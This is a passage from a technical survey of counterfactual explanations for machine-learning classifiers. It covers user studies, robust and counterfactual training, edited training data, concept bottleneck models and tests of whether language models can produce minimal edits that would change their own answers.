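Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, tested real drawings as explanations with 1,150 users of an online drawing game. When the game failed to recognise a drawing of an avocado, for instance, it could show other people's drawings of avocados, or similar drawings from other classes, such as pears. Users who saw drawings of what they had intended felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. The drawings from other classes didn't always have these effects, possibly because they were surprising and exposed the system's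 limits.

This fits the preference for examples over near misses that Rabold and colleagues found. But Cai and colleagues measured what people felt, and a drawing that lowers someone's opinion of a system may make that opinion more accurate. Also, the comparison drawings were stored examples from up to three other classes, so they could differ from the user's drawing in many ways at once.

### Liking an explanation and predicting the system

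Warren and colleagues measured both people's predictions and their opinions in the same experiment. They built a simulated app that uses a person's sex, weight, stomach fullness, units drunk and drinking time to judge whether they are over the alcohol limit for driving. 127 people predicted the app's answer for 40 training cases and then saw the correct answer. One group also saw a counterfactual, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group saw a causal explanation, such as that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and a control group saw only the outcome. Everyone then predicted the app's answer for 40 new cases without any help.

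| Group | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, but only by about two answers in 40, on a task where guessing "over" or "under" would be right half the time. It was also more accurate than the causal group, but that difference could be due to chance. Although the two kinds of explanation helped about equally, people who got counterfactuals were clearly more satisfied with them, and trusted the system more, than people who got causal explanations. Neither satisfaction nor trust was significantly higher with counterfactuals than with no explanation.

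Whichever explanation they saw, people got better between the two phases at cases about sex and stomach fullness, which have only two values each, but not at cases about weight, units or drinking time. Warren and colleagues suggest that the number of values may explain this, since the cases contained 60 different drinking times and 36 different weights. A counterfactual about weight gives one weight at which one person's result would change, and that weight will be different for somebody who has drunk more or eaten less.

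van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, found less benefit. Their participants imagined having diabetes and received advice on insulin doses from a simulated system. One kind of explanation was a contrasting rule, for example that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30. The other kind described two similar past situations, one where the given advice had been right and one where different advice had been. This is close to teaching with an example and a near miss.

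In the first experiment, with 45 people, the rules helped participants identify the factor that had decided the advice and made them feel they understood the system better. But neither kind of explanation made them significantly better at predicting the system's advice in new situations. Across all participants, the correlation between how well they felt they understood the system and how well they predicted its advice was practically zero (−0.007). Several people said they found it hard to apply the explanations to new cases, and some wanted to know why a rule held.

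The second experiment tested how 45 other people used the advice, which was wrong a third of the time. People followed the advice more often with either kind of explanation, even when the advice was wrong, and they didn't make significantly more correct decisions. The experiments had only about 15 people in each group, so they could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, it is worrying that explanations of medical advice clearly increased compliance without clearly improving decisions.

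### Closest or plausible?

Kuhl and colleagues tested whether people learn more from the closest counterfactuals or from plausible ones. Participants ran an imaginary zoo and chose how many leaves of five plants to feed to a pack of aliens, which grew on a good diet and shrank on a bad one. After every two rounds, the game showed them, for each choice, a diet that would have given a better result. One group saw the closest such diet, while the other saw only diets that appeared in the training data, which the researchers defined as plausible.

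The closest counterfactuals taught people better than the plausible ones, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Among the 74 people whose data passed the quality checks, those who saw the closest counterfactuals had larger packs by the end of the 12 rounds, and the difference was statistically reliable in the last two rounds.

The rules of the zoo may explain why. Growth depended on plant 2, but only if the diet included one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four leaves of plant 5. Suppose a player offers three leaves each of plants 2 and 4. Removing one leaf of plant 4 fixes the diet, and that single difference shows what was wrong. If the resulting diet isn't in the training data, a plausible counterfactual has to change something else as well, perhaps adding a leaf of plant 1, which has no effect. The player then sees two differences and may blame the wrong plant.

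Kuhl and colleagues add that closer counterfactuals may feel more plausible because they resemble what the player did, and may give players a motivating sense of having just missed. They also point out that a newcomer to the zoo can't know which diets are realistic. The training data were a sample of all possible diets, chosen partly to make the two kinds of counterfactual differ, so diets in the sample were no more natural than diets outside it. The result is therefore weak evidence against the value of plausibility for loans or digits, where people know what real cases look like. The closest change in the game was also easy to read because it consisted of a few leaves, whereas the closest change to a digit may be a faint grain that no one could learn from.

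People did better with the closest counterfactuals, but in the survey afterwards the two groups found the explanations equally helpful and easy to use. The groups were also about equally good at saying which plants mattered, and neither did much better than chance.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have not changed these conclusions much. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with help from an AI model. Some saw single counterfactuals, some saw ranges of values, some saw scores for the importance of each feature, and some saw no explanation. For the invented bank's applicant, a range might be an income of 80 to 90 with savings of 10 to 15, since every combination within it scores at least 100.

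When people could see the model's prediction, those who also saw ranges estimated the true prices significantly better than those who saw no explanation. The estimated benefit of single counterfactuals was about three-quarters as large and was not significant. The difference between ranges and single counterfactuals was also not significant, so the study doesn't establish that ranges are better.

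When participants then had to predict the model's output, no group did better than any other. In a final task, they could leave the estimate to the model or make their own. The people who had seen ranges chose the model more often than the control group, as long as they could see all the features of the house. People's own estimates were generally worse than the model's, so relying on it more was a good idea here, unlike with the insulin advice. The ranges may therefore have improved the first set of estimates by making people rely more on the prediction, without helping them understand it better.

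*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) shows the same gap between confidence and accuracy for another kind of explanation. Twenty-eight people predicted how GPT-4, an older language model, would answer altered versions of a question, with and without the model's explanation of its original answer. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

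The recent paper *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* tests whether seven standard scores, including the number of features changed and the distance from real data, predict which counterfactuals people like. In the study, 167 people rated 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. The scores generally correlated only weakly with the ratings, and combining several didn't reliably predict the ratings any better. With at most 30 counterfactuals per topic, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, so some scores may still be moderately useful.

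Participants rated whether each explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the classifier's answer was accurate. The five ratings were so closely correlated that a single factor accounted for 74% of their variation. People seem to have formed one overall impression of each explanation, so asking whether they understand it may reveal little more than whether they like it.

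In a pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 20 people preferred the closest counterfactual in 64% of cases. The researchers then followed 41 people through realistic credit applications over two days and developed a two-stage model of how a person chooses. The model predicted the preferred counterfactual 84% of the time, which supports measuring how hard a change is separately for each person. Knowing which change an applicant prefers helps in giving advice, but it doesn't show whether the applicant can now predict the lender's next decision.

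## Can training make a classifier's smallest changes meaningful to people?

The methods described so far look for better ways to explain a trained classifier without changing it. Researchers can also train the classifier differently, so that even a plain search for the smallest change returns something a person recognises. They have tried making classifiers resist small changes, feeding counterfactuals back into training, and training on pairs of examples that people have edited.

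### Training against the worst small change

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce its average loss, a penalty that is high when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. Adversarial training instead reduces the loss on the worst slightly changed version of each example:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the classifier's weights, x is a training image and y is its correct class. Δ is the set of permitted changes δ, such as all those that move no pixel by more than 3% of its range. Training alternates between two steps:

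1. Hold the weights fixed and search for the permitted change that most increases the loss on each image.
2. Hold the changed images fixed and adjust the weights to reduce the loss on them, keeping the original labels.

The invented digit classifier would do badly in this training, because the faint grain shifts its total by 2 while moving each pixel by only 0.051. Suppose a second classifier gives a weight of 0.2 to each of the 40 dark pixels where a pen stroke would turn the 3 into a 9, and a weight of zero to all the others. Moving every pixel by 0.051 shifts its total by only 40 × 0.2 × 0.051 = 0.4. If the two classifiers are about equally accurate on normal images, adversarial training favours the second. The smallest change that adds 2 to the second classifier's total brightens each of the 40 pixels by 0.25, which draws a faint grey stroke. This change is hardly larger than the faint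 grain in straight-line distance (1.6 against 1.4), but a person can see what it means.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found something similar in real networks. They drew each network's gradient as a picture showing which pixels affected the loss most. The pictures looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained ones they followed edges and other visible features. When the researchers used the gradient to change images by much more than in training, the images began to look like members of another class.

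Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, attribute this to the choice of changes that the network is trained to ignore. People ignore a faint grain in a photograph, so a network that has learned to ignore it too is more likely to use the features people use. To test this, the researchers altered one photograph until a network's internal description of it nearly matched that of an unrelated photograph. The altered photograph often still looked like the original when they used an ordinary network, but it came to look like the unrelated one when they used a robust network.

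*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used one robust classifier per dataset, without a generative model, to turn apples into oranges and sketches into realistic pictures. The classifier that produced the most varied pictures covered 1,000 classes and was only 45% accurate, so a classifier can produce convincing changes and still be wrong about most photographs.

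Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that randomized smoothing can produce recognisable gradients, as adversarial training does. Randomized smoothing makes a classifier robust by combining its answers to many noisy copies of an image. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) attributes these gradients to robustness off the data manifold. If a classifier's score barely changes in directions that lead away from real images, its gradient has to point mainly in directions along which real images vary.

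The link is weaker in the other direction, from recognisable gradients to robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, found that training classifiers directly to have recognisable gradients made them considerably more robust. But *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) cites a 2020 experiment in which training against a weak attacker produced recognisable gradients with little or no robustness. Recognisable gradients alone therefore don't show that a classifier has stopped responding to patterns people can't see.

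Even a robust classifier may rely on the wrong visible feature. Santurkar and colleagues found this problem in a classifier for horses and zebras, which relied on the background instead of the animals. The invented wolf classifier, which responds only to snow, would have the same fault. Adversarial training with a limit of 3% would do little to change it, because snow is a large, visible feature that a small attack can't add.

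### What robustness costs

Tsipras and colleagues also showed that robustness can reduce accuracy no matter how much training data there is. They imagined a task with one strong feature, which points to the right class 95% of the time, and many weak ones. If there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging +0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other with a standard deviation of 1, any one of them is nearly useless alone. But their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses it is right about 99.9% of the time.

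An attacker who can move each feature by 0.06 reverses all these small differences, and the classifier is then right only about 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this example, any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on normal cases gets at most 19% under this attack. The robust classifier is easier for people to follow because it doesn't use evidence they couldn't see, but leaving out that evidence also makes it less accurate on normal cases.

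Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured the loss for 186 robust image classifiers published between 2018 and 2024, comparing each with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The table gives averages.

| Images and permitted change | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy, under attack | Loss on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel by up to 3% | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
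| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance up to 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, each pixel by up to 3% | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, each pixel by up to 1.6% | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

Bunzel found an ordinary network of exactly the same design for only about half of the robust classifiers. Counting only those, the loss in accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, falls to 14 points. The best robust classifiers also do much better than the average. On CIFAR-10, the most robust one gets 93.6% of normal images right and 75.3% under attack, but the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of normal images right.

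Recent methods have eased the conflict only slightly. *Generalist++* (2025) raised a robust network's accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs from 64.0% to 65.5%, and its accuracy under attack by about 1 point. A bank or hospital that chose a robust classifier for its explanations might therefore have to accept more wrong decisions.

### Feeding counterfactuals back into training

Counterfactual training, which Altmeyer and colleagues proposed in January 2026, aims directly at plausible and actionable counterfactuals. In each round, the method takes some training examples, picks a different class for each as the target, and searches for a counterfactual. It also picks a real example of the target class at random. It then adjusts the classifier's weights to minimise:

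loss(f(x), y) + λ₁ × [E(x⁺) − E(x′)] + λ₂ × loss(f(x_adv), y) + λ₃ × [E(x⁺)² + E(x′)²]

The first term is the ordinary loss. In the second, x⁺ is the real example, x′ is the counterfactual, and E is the energy from ECCCo, which falls as the classifier's raw score for the target class rises. Reducing this term raises the real example's score and lowers the counterfactual's. As the counterfactuals become more like real examples, the two effects increasingly cancel.

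The third term reuses a point from early in the counterfactual search, before any feature has moved far, as an adversarial example x_adv that should keep its original label y. Adversarial training therefore requires almost no extra computation. The last term keeps the energies from growing too large.

For the invented bank, suppose the search returns an income of 60 and savings of 20, while the real approved customer has an income of 84 and savings of 13. The second term then pushes the weight on income up, because 84 is more than 60, and the weight on savings down, because 13 is less than 20. If the weight on savings fell below the weight on income, the smallest total change would be to raise income, and the search would no longer suggest savings that hardly anyone with that income has.

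Altmeyer and colleagues protect a feature that people can't change, such as age, by copying its value from the counterfactual into the real example before comparing them. Age then contributes nothing to the comparison, so the classifier has to distinguish the two by other features. They prove that this makes a linear classifier relatively less sensitive to the protected feature if the classes have bell-shaped distributions, the features vary independently within each class, and some unprotected feature helps distinguish the classes.

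They compared the method with ordinary training on nine datasets. They measured implausibility by average distance, as they had for ECCCo, and by comparing the whole set of counterfactuals with the whole set of real examples. Sensitivity is an estimate of how much the protected feature contributes to the classifier's output.

| Data | Cut in implausibility, average distance | Cut in implausibility, whole sets | Sensitivity, ordinary training | Sensitivity, counterfactual training |
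|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, separate clusters | 26% | 51% | 30.69 | 0.21 |
| Artificial, circles | 59% | 94% | 19.20 | 6.96 |
| Artificial, crescents | 20% | no clear effect | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Artificial, overlapping clusters | no clear effect | no clear effect | 24.55 | 0.59 |
| Income | no clear effect | 34% | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Californian housing | 11% | 63% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Credit card default | 10% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.00 |
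| Consumer credit | 11% | 25% | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Handwritten digits | 6% | no clear effect | 0.35 | 0.17 |

The largest gains were on artificial data with two features. On the real tabular data, the average distance fell by at most about a tenth. Altmeyer and colleagues think the method couldn't find enough valid counterfactuals to learn from in the income data because those data contain many categories, such as occupation. The digits looked more recognisable after counterfactual training, although the measured improvement was small.

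These figures include only searches that reached the target class. On the income data, 68% of searches did so after counterfactual training, compared with 99% after ordinary training, and the drop was similar on the credit card default data. Some of the improvement may therefore come from leaving out people for whom the search now fails. Altmeyer and colleagues expect longer searches to recover some of these cases. They used ECCCo both to train and to test the classifiers, so the gains might be smaller with another search method.

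The two credit datasets show that easier recourse isn't evidence that a classifier has stopped using a protected feature. For consumer credit, counterfactuals that left age alone needed changes 66% smaller than before, but the classifier's estimated sensitivity to age more than quadrupled. For credit card default, its sensitivity to age fell to zero, but the changes became 18% larger. Protecting age also doesn't stop a classifier from using close substitutes for it, such as the number of years someone has held a bank account.

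Counterfactual training had little effect on accuracy, except on the consumer credit data, where accuracy fell substantially. All nine datasets are small by current standards, and the only images are handwritten digits. It is still unclear whether the method would work on photographs, where the smallest changes are hardest to understand.

### Teaching with edited reviews

Winston's teacher decided which small difference the pupil should learn from. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) gave that role to hundreds of online workers. They asked the workers to edit film reviews to reverse their sentiment, from negative to positive or positive to negative, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Kaushik and his colleagues then trained classifiers on the original and edited reviews together.

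One reviewer complained of "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave 3 stars out of 10. The editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8. A program that counts words, trained on the original alone, would treat "scenes" and "sports" as signs of a bad review, just like "worst". If it is trained on both versions, each shared word occurs once in a negative review and once in a positive one, so only the changed word and rating help it tell the two apart.

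This near miss has two differences, so the program can't determine from this pair whether the word or the rating mattered. "Wildest" also isn't reliable praise, which the program could learn only from other reviews.

The table compares classifiers trained on 3,400 reviews, either all originals or half originals and half edited versions. One classifier weighs individual words, and the other is BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text.

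| Training reviews | Word weights, original reviews | Word weights, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| Originals and edited versions | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

When trained only on the original reviews, the word-based classifier did barely better than guessing on the edited ones. It had learned, for example, to treat "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Editors had no reason to change the genre, so both words lost their influence once the classifier was trained on each original together with its edited version.

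Part of the gain on edited reviews may come from learning the editors' habits, since BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time. But training on the pairs also raised BERT's accuracy on texts that no one had edited, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

*Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (2020) uses the pairs more directly, by training the classifier so that its gradient points from one member of a pair towards the other. The gradient gives the direction of the classifier's smallest change, so this training pushes that change towards the one a person made. Compared with training on the pairs alone, it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 91.2% on edited reviews and from 82.0% to 83.8% on originals. These gains don't show that a counterfactual search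 would return a sensible edit.

### Pairs teach only what the editors changed

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a weakness in this kind of teaching. In the task they studied, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose the first sentence describes two children eating pizza, and the second says two children are eating something. An editor creates a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence. A word-counting program learns from this pair that the verb matters and that "two" does not, because "two" appears in both versions. It may then miss the contradiction if someone changes "two" to "three".

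Winston's program avoided this problem. When the teacher pushed the pillars together, the top of the near miss was still supported, but the program kept its rule that an arch's top must be supported. A statistical learner treats whatever an example and its near miss share as irrelevant, so training it on one feature can weaken what it had learned about another.

Joshi and He proved this for a simple linear classifier with relevant and misleading features. If editors change every relevant feature, the classifier learns to ignore the misleading ones. If they change only some, it can't distinguish the relevant features they left unchanged from the misleading ones. Under the proof's assumptions, training on pairs gives worse results than training without them when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the relevant signal.

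They then trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 1,400 examples at a time, using pairs with only one kind of edit, and tested it on several kinds.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Numbers changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

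Each kind of pair helped with its own kind of edit and hurt with the others. Some scores varied by about 5 points between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the fall from 69.3% to 55.0% is too large to be explained that way. The pattern was weaker for yes-or-no questions about a text, where pairs with replaced words also helped with edits that changed numbers.

With the same number of examples, mixing more kinds of edit improved accuracy on sentences from other sources. But even with the full mixture of human edits, RoBERTa got only 70.0% of those sentences right after training on the pairs, compared with 73.8% after training on the same number of ordinary examples. RoBERTa also learned a new shortcut from the pairs. Editors had often created contradictions by adding a word such as "not", and on a test where negation was misleading, accuracy fell from 57.5%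 to 49.6%.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about the same task. It found no clear reason to pay for edited sentences as training data if editing a sentence takes as long as writing a new one.

Joshi and He suggested having language models write more varied edits, which people would then label. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to make looser edits than the minimal ones people had been asked to make. Classifiers trained on these edits did better than those trained on human edits for most reviews from other sources, but not for counterfactuals that people had written. A classifier may therefore learn more about sentiment in general from larger changes, but less about the small changes people make.

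*COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) automatically edited pairs of images and captions. Training on about 21,000 of these examples made a model better at matching images with captions, both on familiar data and on data from elsewhere. Removing the examples that people had labelled incorrectly made little difference. If mistakes in the pairs hardly matter, some of the benefit may come from more varied data rather than from the exact contrast that a near miss is supposed to teach.

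### Using near misses as an exam

Edited examples can also test whether a classifier changes its answer when it should. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to edit test examples slightly, usually in ways that changed the right answer. The edited versions of one example form a contrast set. The researchers counted how often a model got the original and every edited version right.

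The experts worked without looking at the model's answers, so that its particular faults wouldn't influence their edits. This makes a contrast set nearly the opposite of a collection of adversarial examples, in which the model's answer changes but the right answer doesn't.

On film reviews, BERT got 93.8% of the originals right but only 84.2% of the edited versions, and it got both versions of a review right 77.8% of the time. People scored about 94% on both versions, so the edited reviews weren't simply harder. A program for analysing grammar did much worse. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs with "talks", but if the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, that phrase belongs with "demanded". The program got every version of a sentence right in only 17.3% of the sets edited this way. It seemed to decide mostly from the words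 before the ending, and its high scores on standard tests had not revealed this fault.

These results are for models from 2020, and newer ones may do far better. But even a high score wouldn't show that a classifier's decision boundary is right, because experts can't try every small change to an example. Gardner and colleagues therefore say that contrast sets can only show that a boundary is wrong. A classifier can misuse a feature and still pass if the people who edit the training examples and the people who edit the test examples both overlook that feature.

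## Would a shared set of features close the gap?

Browne and Swift argue that a changed pixel explains nothing because it has no meaning for a person. If they are right, a search could instead look for changes to properties that people can name, such as snow, stripes or a beard, which researchers call concepts. A concept-level search describes the input as a list of concepts and changes as few as possible until the classifier's answer changes. It then presents the result in words or as a new picture.

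Suppose another invented classifier for wolves and huskies uses three concepts. It gives a photograph 2 points for snow, 1 for yellow eyes and 1 for long legs, and labels it "wolf" if the total is at least 3. A photograph with all three scores 4. Removing either the yellow eyes or the long legs would lower the score to 3, so the label would still be "wolf". Removing the snow would lower it to 2, and the label would change to "husky". The counterfactual with the fewest changes is therefore the same animal on bare ground, which anyone can understand.

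### Searching among named concepts

Akula, Wang and Zhu (2020), in *CoCoX*, look for what they call a fault-line, the smallest set of concepts to add to an image or delete from it so that the classifier gives a specified different answer. They report that their explanations significantly outperformed other leading methods. As *CX-ToM* (2021) describes the search, the method first picks the concepts relevant to the current class and to the alternative from a collection mined from the training images. It then looks for a minimal set of these that would change the answer.

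*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) applies the idea to errors, such as a photograph of a zebra that a classifier mistook for an African hunting dog. The user sets up a library of concepts, and the method scores them to show which changes would correct the mistake. It also constrains the changes to keep them realistic, which CoCoX did not do, and it can analyse a batch of mistakes together.

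These methods find concepts in a classifier that was built without them, whereas a concept bottleneck model has them built in. One part, g, scores the input on concepts that people have defined, and a second part, f, predicts the class from those scores. *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives the example of grading arthritis from an image through concepts such as "bone spurs" and "narrow joint space". A doctor can overwrite a score and see whether the grade changes, which is a counterfactual in the doctor's own terms.

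Using concepts doesn't protect a model from the kind of faint grain that turned a 3 into a 9, because g still takes pixels as input. A change too small to see could flip its score for snow. A concept-level search never returns such a change, but only because it edits the scores directly and skips g. Whoever chooses the concepts also decides what counts as one change, as with the list of permitted swaps in GeNME.

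### Drawing the changed concepts

A new concept list still has to become a picture. C-VCE, the method in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, puts a concept layer inside a diffusion model. It works on a compressed version of the photograph. At each denoising step, the model estimates which concepts are present, and the user's choice overrides the estimate, for example by switching "smiling" from 0 to 1. The model predicts the noise twice, once with the user's concepts and once with its own estimates, and combines the two predictions:

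(1 + w) × prediction with the user's concepts − w × prediction with the estimated concepts

A larger w exaggerates the effect of the user's choice, and the main tests used a w of 3. C-VCE also calculates which parts of the image most affect a classifier's answer. It applies the combined prediction to those parts and pulls the rest back towards the original.

The researchers compared C-VCE with L-DVCE, a version of DVCE that also works on compressed images, using photographs of celebrities.

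| Result | C-VCE | L-DVCE |
|---|---|---|
| "Smiling" edits that reached the target answer | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Average change to the image | 0.0156 | 0.0227 |
| Edited pictures in which a face detector failed | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| "Beard" edits to women that reached the target answer | 1.3% | 74.8% |

C-VCE made smaller changes and damaged fewer faces, but it succeeded slightly less often. The test has little to do with finding the fewest concepts, because the user picks the concept to change, and here it was the same attribute that the classifier had to detect. It explains very little to say that the classifier would label a face as smiling if the face smiled, so the test mainly shows that C-VCE can draw the change.

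The last row shows a problem with staying close to the data. Bearded women are rare in these photographs, so C-VCE hardly ever produced one. The researchers regard this as a strength, but somebody who wants to know how a classifier treats bearded women would get no answer from it. When the researchers switched on "male", C-VCE kept long hair but removed make-up, so a single change to the list changed more than one thing in the picture.

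### Information hidden in the concept scores

The main objection to concept bottlenecks is leakage, which means that the scores carry information other than the concepts they are named after. One common way of training these models encourages it, because it adjusts both parts together to minimise:

loss(f(g(x)), y) + λ × loss(g(x), c)

Here c is the list of correct concepts and y is the correct class. The second term rewards accurate concept scores, but the first rewards any score that helps f predict the correct class.

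Suppose the only concept is snow, and every photograph of a wolf or a husky shows snow. The first part could give the wolves a snow score of 0.95 and the huskies 0.75. Both are well above 0.5, so the model would pass any test of whether it recognises snow. The second part could answer "wolf" whenever the score is above 0.85 and be right every time. The counterfactual explanation would be that the wolf would have been classified as a husky if there had been a little less snow, even though the amount of snow did not affect the classification. In one respect this is worse than a list of pixels, because a reader can see that the pixels make no sense.

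One possible fix is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the second part receives it. Both kinds of photograph then get a 1, which removes the hidden signal. The model can no longer tell the animals apart unless someone adds a concept that distinguishes them, such as eye colour. Rounding therefore makes the explanation more trustworthy but reduces accuracy wherever the list of concepts is incomplete.

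Another reply is to train the first part on the concept labels alone and the second part afterwards. Training then doesn't reward the first part for encoding extra information in the scores. The scores may still leak some by accident, for example if wolves tend to stand in deeper snow and so get slightly higher scores. A designer could also give the second part a separate, openly declared input for everything the concepts leave out. That would preserve accuracy, but a concept-level counterfactual would then describe only some of the evidence.

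In C-VCE, some information reaches the new picture without passing through the concept layer. The part that draws the picture receives the concepts, a description of the image from before the concept layer, and further details that bypass the layer. It needs this extra information to preserve a person's identity, but as a result the concept list doesn't determine everything in the new picture.

### Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

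With text, a model and its reader already share a vocabulary, and a language model can write its own counterfactual. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven language models could produce the smallest edit to an input that would change their answer.

To find the smallest edit that would change the model's answer, the researchers used tasks with only two to four features and listed every combination. The tasks were to predict house prices, people's incomes and whether patients had heart disease. For house prices, the features were the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors and the size in square feet, which gave 1,600 possible houses. The researchers described each house in words and asked the model whether it would cost more than $1.5 million. The answers gave them the model's entire decision boundary. They then asked the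 model to change each house so that the model's answer would have been different, and submitted the changed house in a new conversation.

They measured changes by Gower's distance, which divides the change in each numerical feature by that feature's range and averages the results. The largest possible distance is 1. One more bedroom, on a scale from 1 to 5, is a change of 0.25 in one of four features, which adds about 0.06 to the distance. An extra 1,000 square feet adds about 0.03.

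When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the edits nearly always changed the model's answer, but they were far too large. OpenAI's o3 changed its answer every time, but when asked to push a house over $1.5 million, it returned the largest house on the list in 46% of cases, with 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms, 4 floors and 10,000 square feet. Readers learn almost nothing about where the model's decision boundary lies from knowing that it considers such a large house expensive.

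The researchers then explained the distance measure and asked for the smallest edit that would change the model's answer. Most of the edits were now too small to change it. On the income task, the average share that succeeded fell from 97% to 36%. The table gives o3's results. Overshoot is how much further an edit went than necessary, averaged over the edits that succeeded.

| Task | Overshoot, any change | Overshoot, smallest change requested | Exactly the smallest, any change | Exactly the smallest, smallest change requested |
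|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 26.2% |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0% | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0% | 17.5% |

With the second request, only about 40% of o3's edits changed its answer, but roughly half of those were the smallest possible. Anyone who can query the model can find the edits that work by submitting them again. A clinician who doesn't check may wrongly tell a patient that a slightly lower blood pressure would have changed the prediction.

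Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause and found the same pattern with three other distance measures and with 20 rewordings of the request. Unstable answers didn't explain the failures, since 91% of one model's failed edits also failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. Arithmetic wasn't the whole problem, because the reasoning models could compare distances almost perfectly. But in the 30 written chains of reasoning that the researchers read, one of these models never tried to predict its own answer, and it often treated the classifier as a separate system that it couldn't inspect. Telling it to predict its own answers at each step raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

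Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, also found that models' answers were often inconsistent with their own counterfactual reasoning. Mayne and colleagues tested models well behind current ones, so their percentages may be out of date, but they found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance on this task.

### What the 2026 studies add

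Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that model size matters a great deal. They tested ten models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another, asking each model for minimal edits that would change its answer. Among the Llama models, the edited film reviews changed the answer 3% of the time for the model with 1 billion parameters, 44% for 3 billion, 80% for 8 billion and 82% for 70 billion. Most of the gain came between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested had 27 billion, which may be partly why they saw no such trend.

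The high success rates don't show that the larger models had found their decision boundaries. In one example from Kalyvas and colleagues, a sentence describing a film as dull, predictable and unable to engage its audience is rewritten to call it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. Changing one or two of those words might have been enough to change the classification. There are far too many possible reviews to test each one and find the smallest edit, so the study measures only how much of the original text remains.

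It also compares the edits with passages that people had marked as evidence for the correct answer. For the smallest models, between 26% and 34% of the edits fell within those passages, and for the largest, between 50% and 59%. Even with a shared vocabulary, then, a large part of what these models changed was text that people had not marked. (The people may not have marked everything relevant.)

Asking a model to list the decisive words first and then change only those usually made its edits smaller and closer to the marked passages. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this also made the edits less faithful, but their figures are mixed. Compared with the plain request, it raised the success rate in 11 of 20 cases and lowered it in 9, including both tasks for the three largest Qwen models. An edit can therefore look more like a human's without explaining the model any better.

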